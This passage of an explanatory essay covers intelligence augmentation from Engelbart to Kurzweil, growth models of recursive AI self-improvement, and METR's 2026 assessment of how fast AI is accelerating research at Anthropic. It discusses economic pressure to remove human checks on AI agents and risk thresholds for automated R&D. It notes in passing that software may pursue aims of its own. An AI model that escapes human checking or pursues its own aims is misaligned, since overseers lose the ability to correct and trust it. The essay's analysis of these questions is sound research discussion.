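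The experiment showed that a clumsy tool makes handwriting worse, as anyone would expect. The rest is plausible speculation. A more direct test would give two groups the same difficult planning problem, let only one group use ordinary pencils, and have judges compare the plans.

### Two loops

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers because they were already used to computers and it is easy to tell whether a program works. The researchers were programmers too, since they had to write programs to build their tools. He proposed a group of four to six people who would work on making themselves better programmers. They would build a rough tool quickly, use it to build the next one, and put off careful measurement unless a year or so passed without obvious gains.

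Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' own tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into systems for outsiders. People now call this approach bootstrapping. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a laboratory where one shared computer served twelve display workstations at once. In her essay for the Institute of Network Cultures, Maudet recalls that Engelbart's team also invented the mouse and demonstrated several people editing a document together.

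Engelbart published his plan three years before Good described the intelligence explosion, and in both, each improvement makes the next one easier. But in Good's version, people only have to build the first ultraintelligent machine, which would then design its own successors. In Engelbart's, people use each new tool, learn the methods that go with it, judge whether it helps, and decide what to build next.

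The time people need to learn new tools makes a large difference to the speed of progress. Suppose Engelbart's group needs one month to learn a new set of tools and five months to build the next set, and each set halves the building time. The first round takes 6 months, the second 3.5 and the third 2.25. Since every round includes a month of learning, progress speeds up and then levels off at nearly one round a month. Good's machines would not have to wait for people to learn anything, although slow experiments or chip production might limit their progress.

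Engelbart thought a determined programme could bring gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. A jet is perhaps a hundred times as fast as a horse on a long journey, so the comparison implies an enormous but finite gain rather than an intelligence explosion.

Engelbart counted training as part of the system, so he disagreed with AI researchers about whether people or computers should adapt. He recalled that in the early 1970s these researchers wrote proposals for computers that would adapt to people, who would not need to change or learn anything. He found this "just so antithetical to me", according to a quotation in the Institute of Network Cultures essay. He was prepared to ask a lot of users. In a fictional demonstration in his 1962 report, people from fields such as law and biology need fifteen hours of training before they can do impressive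 work, and three of them together are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without the system. He invented these figures to illustrate his hopes, so they aren't evidence of what such systems achieve.

### Vinge's other road

A long section of Vinge's 1993 essay, which is famous for announcing the end of the human era, recommends work on interfaces. Vinge wanted readers to recognise that research on networks and interfaces is as profound, and potentially as wild, as AI. He was not asking anyone to ignore AI or cut its funding. He thought every improvement in people's access to information already added to natural intelligence, and he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test of the time.

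Most of the projects he listed were ones that an ordinary computer science department could take on:

- Programs and displays that let people use their intuition on problems usually left to machines, such as hill climbing, where a program looks for the best solution by making one small improvement after another.
- Art that combines a computer's graphics with a person's taste, as a real partnership and not only to save labour.
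- Chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer.
- Interfaces that free people from sitting in front of a computer.
- Decision support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Local networks that make a group of people more effective than its members are separately.
- The internet as a combined tool of people and machines, which he thought was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

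He also suggested direct connections to the nervous system. Even 100 bits per second, he wrote, would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on what we have should be easier than finding out what we are and then making a machine that is all of that. This is reasonable, but people can often build something new without understanding or improving the natural version, as aircraft designers did without improving birds. So far AI has advanced faster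 than Vinge's reasoning would suggest, because developers could train capable language models without first working out how people think.

Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change instead of being left behind, but he gave up this hope by the end of his discussion. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from nothing might be more benign than an amplified human. He felt sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

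His essay also shows that expecting the singularity does not have to lead people to neglect interface design. Lanier feared that believers might stop designing technology to serve humans, but one of the forecast's best-known advocates drew up a list of interface projects because he expected the singularity. This one example does not show what most believers do.

### Merger and integration

Kurzweil takes amplification much further with the merger he expects by 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he predicts that microscopic devices will connect the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and he regards the merged people as still human. A critic could answer that if the machine part is a million times larger, the biological part contributes very little, and the human stays involved mainly because Kurzweil counts the machine as part of the person. Whether he is right to count it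 depends on what makes someone the same person, and interface design can't settle that question.

HCI researchers have used similar language for something much more modest. In *Paradigm shift from Human Computer Interaction to Integration*, Farooq and Grudin (2017) argued that human-computer interaction was giving way to human-computer integration. For decades, they wrote, a computer had responded to its user's last command and then waited for the next one. By 2017 it was doing more between commands, such as preparing a web page that the user seemed likely to open next. They therefore thought designers should study the person and the software together, as partners that each act with some independence.

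In 2017, a browser that loaded a page early was a rather weak example of software as a partner. An agent that works through four hundred invoices overnight is a much better one, so their idea has become more useful. However, they proposed it for a conference discussion session and did not test whether designers who think of software this way make better products.

Farooq and Grudin themselves warned that if software seems considerate in one situation, people may assume it is considerate in general. They also warned that a software partner may have its own aims, as when a website tries to keep visitors who want to finish their business and leave. They noted that Licklider had allowed about five years for the phase before partnership, which had taken fifty.

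### The slow partner

Licklider observed that as automation advanced in some large control systems of the 1950s, the remaining human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested that these systems were "humanly extended machines", rather than examples of the "mechanically extended man", another writer's phrase for a person with better tools. As engineers learn to automate more of those jobs, there is less reason to employ the operators.

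The main objection to augmentation is that people will be removed from all partnerships with computers, because computers keep getting faster and people do not. The faster the computer gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Suppose an AI agent takes one minute over each step of a job and a person takes nine minutes to check it. Each step takes ten minutes, so a company that drops the check works ten times as fast. If the next agent needs only six seconds per step, dropping the check makes the company 91 times as fast.

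Competition makes automation hard to resist. Vinge argued that every advance brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He was writing about bans on superhuman machines, but the argument applies equally to a company that promises to keep people involved while its rivals do not.

Supporters of augmentation can reply that the nine minutes depend partly on the interface. Licklider needed hours to convert his data and seconds to understand the graph. If a designer could summarise a hundred steps so well that a person could check them all in nine minutes, checking would add only 5.4 seconds to each six-second step. Dropping the check would then make the company less than twice as fast, and many companies might accept the slower pace to avoid expensive mistakes. This is a good answer as long as the summary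 shows the errors that matter. But each time the agent became faster, designers would have to improve the summaries again to keep people involved.

Another reply is that choosing goals is different from carrying out steps. A person can hand over a great deal of work and still decide its purpose, which takes little time by comparison. Engelbart imagined something like this in his fictional demonstration, where the computer takes charge of defining a new concept and asks the user questions, and the user can later take the definition apart and check it. The reply is strongest where people's goals differ from those of the machine's owner, as with the visitors who want to leave the website. It is weaker where nobody can tell whether the machine has achieved the goal, because then the person is only nominally in charge.

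Neither reply shows that a person will always add something to a machine that is better at every part of the job, and measurements of human-AI teams have so far given mixed results. The safest defence of augmentation is therefore Licklider's. He granted that machines may one day manage without people and asked what would be most useful until then. The strength of this defence depends on how long that period lasts. An interface that takes five years to develop is worth building if people will use it for fifteen years, but not if machines take over the work in three. Someone who expects AI research to need no people by the end of 2028 should prefer tools that designers can finish within months, such as better ways to check what agents have done.

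## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade: the growth models

Most supporters and critics of the forecast accept that better AI systems can help researchers build still better ones. They disagree about whether each improvement would come sooner than the last. Several groups have studied this question with an equation that economists had developed to model how research affects productivity. The equation cannot settle the dispute by itself, but it narrows the disagreement to a few measurable quantities.

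### The growth equation

The equation comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A stands for software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. The speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is research effort and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6).

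The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.4, each doubling takes that staff 1.32 (2^0.4) times as long as the one before. A fixed staff's progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero, which fits Thorstad's point that researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose AI systems do all the research. When their software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so L doubles whenever A does. The extra researchers multiply the pace by 2^λ, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

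The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. It is the number of doublings of software efficiency that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. At exactly 1 they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but the dividing line is 1 in his version too.)

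In this model the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He thinks it may give a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The second takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1 and the sixth 6. These times add up to a finite total:

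12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. On a graph, A would climb ever more steeply towards a vertical line at month 93, called a vertical asymptote.

If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The software keeps improving, but the sixth doubling takes 24 months and the eleventh takes 48.

The asymptote disappears if there is a limit to how short a doubling can be. Suppose that designing, training and testing better software takes at least 3 months per doubling. In the first case, this minimum doesn't affect the first ten doublings, which take 70 months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The eleventh would have taken 3 months anyway, and every later doubling also takes 3 months, so growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year. At month 93, A is about 200,000 times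 its starting level instead of infinite.

| Case | Months to 32-fold | Months to 1,000-fold | Months to 33,000-fold | Months to a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, no floor | 46 | 70 | 81 | 87 |
| r = 1.5, floor of 3 months | 46 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| r = 1 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| r = 0.75 | 81 | 242 | 565 | 1,211 |

The floor makes little practical difference for a long time. After 100 months, the software in the case with a floor is still about a million times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 56 times with r at 0.75.

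The constant c changes how fast growth happens but not whether the doublings get shorter or longer. If c were six times as large in the fading case, the first doubling would take 2 months and the first ten would take 40 months, compared with 70 in the explosive case. Someone who watched only those ten doublings could easily mistake the fading loop for the explosive one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model with delayed feedback. Rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

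The value of r alone does not determine the date of the asymptote either. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the one before, so the asymptote would come after 179 months instead of 93.

### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to finish a better system before it can help them build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that this makes a true asymptote much harder to reach. He focuses on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one better system to the next.

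If every generation takes a month, only 93 generations fit into 93 months. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however large the gains are. The same is true if generation times shrink but never fall below some minimum.

Growth can still be faster than exponential under these conditions. In one of Ord's examples, an AI system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the system would improve by 120% in the twelfth month and end the year about 310 times as capable as it began. Its rate of improvement would keep rising, but its capability would never become infinite.

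This example also shows why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. At the first month's rate, capability would take more than seven months to double. By the tenth month it doubles in one month, and later in less, but the generation time stays at one month throughout. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote. The 3-month floor in the worked case was stricter than a floor on generation time, because it also made growth exponential again.

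An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation is enough, as in Yudkowsky's argument about computing speed. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times also approach zero, but too slowly. The first ten generations take 35 months, the first hundred 62 and the first thousand 90, and the total keeps rising without limit.

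Ord proves that the gains must also add up without limit, but this is a weak requirement, since adding the same small amount in every generation would be enough. Even enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system may need only seconds to redesign its harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. But the harness is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so the gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. Better ways of training the underlying model can take months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades.

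Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. The growth rate would then climb as AI took over the research and generation times fell. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until it levelled off near some upper limit. The first worked case with a floor follows the same pattern, but without the upper limit.

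His analysis answers part of Walsh and Thorstad's objection about scales. Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale. But if a measure goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two cannot create or remove an asymptote. A scale that stops at 100%, such as the share of questions a system answers correctly, can still remove one.

Ord's most important result for testing the forecast is that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because it depends on returns and generation times at levels nobody has reached. In the worked case, the first ten doublings do not show whether there is a floor. He still considers measurements useful evidence, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that self-improvement could be dangerous without an asymptote, since making research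 ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress each year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) showed that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. If research effort triples every year but efficiency takes two years to triple, r is 0.5.

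In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that research effort was rising across a range of industries, products and firms, while research productivity, the progress that each unit of effort brings, was falling. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that steady growth, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, requires more and more research, which in the equation means that β is above zero.

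The loop fades only if β exceeds λ, so falling productivity alone is not enough. In the explosive case above, each doubling involves twice as many researchers as the previous one and takes 0.87 times as long, so it uses 74% more researcher-months. Productivity falls the whole time, even though progress speeds up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each further improvement takes more work.

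The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas applied this kind of analysis to AI in 2026. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Their evidence comes from AI research itself, but like Bloom's result, the rising cost supports a β above zero without distinguishing between the two worked cases, since costs would rise in both.

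Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, were more favourable to the forecast. They asked whether, once AI systems could do all AI research, software could keep improving faster and faster without more chips. They looked at how much research effort had improved AI algorithms in the past, relying heavily on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in the simple model means that r could be above 1.

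Eth and Davidson accept Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find, but argue that a workforce of AI researchers would grow as the software improved, unlike a fixed human staff. One weakness is that the estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they apply to AI researchers only if λ and β stay roughly the same.

λ might be lower. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running many AI agents in parallel helps them solve many problems faster, but helps much less with harder problems. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast. If it is 0.2, they make progress only 4 times as fast. With β at 0.4, that drop in λ lowers r from 1.5 to 0.5. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and the existing data describes today's agents. Later ones may work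 together better.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a small test that supports him. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could keep finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it gives only a rough idea of how quickly their returns diminish.

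Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model includes diminishing returns to parallel labour, the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and a limit on how far software can improve. This limit matters even if r is well above 1. If software could become only a thousand times as efficient, the explosive case above would end after 70 months, just as its doublings were getting down to 3 months.

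### How much a better system adds to research

The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues instead tried to measure how much software improvements increase an AI system's abilities, and how much those abilities then add to research.

They put r at about 1, because estimates suggest that AI software efficiency, research staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Their figures imply that doubling software efficiency raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

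They made a rough comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half instead of doubling it. They concluded that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

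The 9% is probably too high. The authors think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and point out that labour is only one input to research. In a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same calculation would give 2% to 4% per point. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

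However, the 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled every year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this is making research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, r may be below 1 and the threshold above 15%.

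An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. The authors expect each additional point to matter more as AI improves, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. *Iron Makes Iron* recounts METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. That finding is consistent with the authors' expectation, though growth in computing power may also have contributed to the faster rate.

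These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI did all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is now, when people still do much of it. The available estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much research effort increases as AI systems improve, which the simple model takes for granted. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team called the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

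### Computing power, experiments and data

Even if AI systems could do all the thinking that research requires, they would still need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and the other 90% went to experiments and other preliminary work. AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips might therefore spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

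How serious this problem is depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a delivery company needs one driver per van, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would achieve nothing extra. But researchers may be able to design better experiments and so run fewer of them. If research effort grew with the square root of both labour and computing power (an exponent of 0.5 for each), a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would make research effort about 32 times as large.

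Past data cannot easily distinguish these possibilities, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew at similar rates. Whitfill and Wu tried to tell the possibilities apart in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe that paper's findings as inconclusive.

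Eth and Davidson considered two such obstacles: experiments need a lot of computing power, and training a new AI system from scratch takes months. They replied that better algorithms have already made experiments and training more efficient, so further improvements could keep making them faster. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. This is a good reply as long as experiments of that size remain informative. If researchers need larger experiments to find improvements for larger models, those experiments will use up some or all of the efficiency gain.

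There is some evidence that algorithmic progress helps large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that it made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models about 2.5 times. Some improvements may therefore bring their full benefit only when developers also use more computing power. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would gain less from new algorithms than past progress suggests. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed number of chips, they or their AI systems might look for different methods.

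Data could also hold back self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor material out of existing text seems to give only a one-time gain, but developers can keep creating new tasks for models to practise on, and AI systems could help. They also cite a study suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the data they have. If that is right, a shortage of data may not matter much.

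AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it cannot. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining part.

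AI might also become extremely good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making algorithms run faster, without improving much at less clearly defined work. Software efficiency could then rise very quickly while the wider economy changed much more slowly.

Companies can also respond to shortages by buying more chips. As AI systems improve, they earn their owners more money, which can pay for the computing power and data needed to improve them further. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Houlden and two colleagues in World Commerce Review, reported that the world's stock of AI computing power had doubled every seven months since 2022. Such reinvestment could strengthen a self-improvement loop that would otherwise fade, but it works more slowly than software improvement and depends on public consent to new data centres. According to Cunningham and colleagues,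 local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI companies could measure these limits much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, that would support the view that computing power limits self-improvement. The managers would be guessing, but they would know much more than outsiders about how their teams use researchers and chips.

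## Whether AI is speeding up AI research: the measurements

The growth models depend on how much faster research goes as AI systems improve, and most of the data for estimating this belongs to a few companies. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent part of 2026 inside one of them, Anthropic, and its findings are the best evidence so far. Testing models from outside is getting less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models are quickly gaining the abilities needed for AI research and development (R&D), and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

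### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on staffing, training runs, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, as well as test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

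Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

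METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, the scores rose about as much in the latest year as they previously did in two.

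News reports give different ranges because METR published several. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects statistical noise in one analysis. Other ways of analysing the same benchmark data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on the interviews and internal records, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. That last range reflects the view of most of the staff on the project, who still disagreed among themselves, rather than a calculation from a formula.

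The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. A third possible explanation is that other companies sped up less. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

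Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

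### From a faster score to a cause

A rising score shows that progress sped up. To conclude that AI caused the speed-up, METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, look for other changes that could explain the difference, and judge how much of it was left to attribute to AI.

The most obvious alternative explanation is computing power, because developers have long improved models by training them on more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the result more striking. If growth in computing power had supplied half of the old pace and continued to supply the same amount, everything else would have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old total, nearly a threefold increase. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because it would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

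METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The figure is easy to misread, because it is a share of the increase and not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without the added help from AI, the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation for METR's other figures gives a fairly wide range:

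| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without the added help from AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

The weakest part of the inference is its baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 13 points instead of 10, a year of 19 points would be only about 1.5 times the normal pace.

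The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is poor evidence that AI caused the change. The case that AI was responsible depends more on the following months and on evidence that Anthropic removed.

The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, so it may exaggerate improvement in less clearly defined work. On many of the tests, the best models already get nearly everything right and have little room to show further gains. But METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low. Growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

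### More an assistant than a researcher

According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain comes from people using AI as an assistant. This is still partial self-improvement. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important contributions alone.

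Employees' estimates of their productivity gains are far larger than a doubling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

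Even accurate answers would not directly measure how much faster the company is moving. Individuals could code 12 times as fast while the company only doubles its pace. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for waiting while a model trains. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes about 5.4 days, so it finishes 1.8 times as fast.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI tools on some of their tasks and not on others. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% has little relevance to 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason for caution about self-reports. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's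 staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say AI has multiplied productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets an earlier fourfold claim strictly. On this interpretation, Anthropic would have to be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to lose them and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

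The eightfold rise in code that each engineer merges is easier to count. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a note that others at METR dispute, Kwa (2026) argued that it still implies a large effect. He calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's effective output has more than doubled. For instance, if output grew with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much output. His conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about quality, which is the one Lanier would have doubted.

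### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in the confidential version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall speed-up had passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Nobody can measure this quantity to within a few per cent, so "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

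The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to treat certain levels of acceleration as warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

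Anthropic's estimates later rose. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The report on Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave about 1.7. METR's estimate was 1.9, mainly because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training the three most recent between July and October. If newer models lie above the trend set by earlier ones, progress may still be speeding up, but with only three models, the difference could be partly due to chance.

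Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much of its research AI directs. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These ratings describe who does the work, but a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without getting results any sooner.

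McCandlish replied to METR that many of its conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up research, although "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

### What the public measures show

Judging only by publicly available models, one could reasonably see little acceleration in the past year. Mowshowitz grants that these models are consistent with a single jump in ability, with the Mythos generation, and growth at the earlier rate otherwise. The data stop fitting this pattern only when he includes Anthropic's internal models. AI companies use their best systems before anyone else can, so public data shows the effects late.

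A longer series does show an acceleration, but it started too early for AI systems doing research to have caused much of it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's revised estimates for 2026, calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The post says growth sped up because developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Spending on a new method can grow much faster than the total budget only until it takes up a large share of that budget, so the post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

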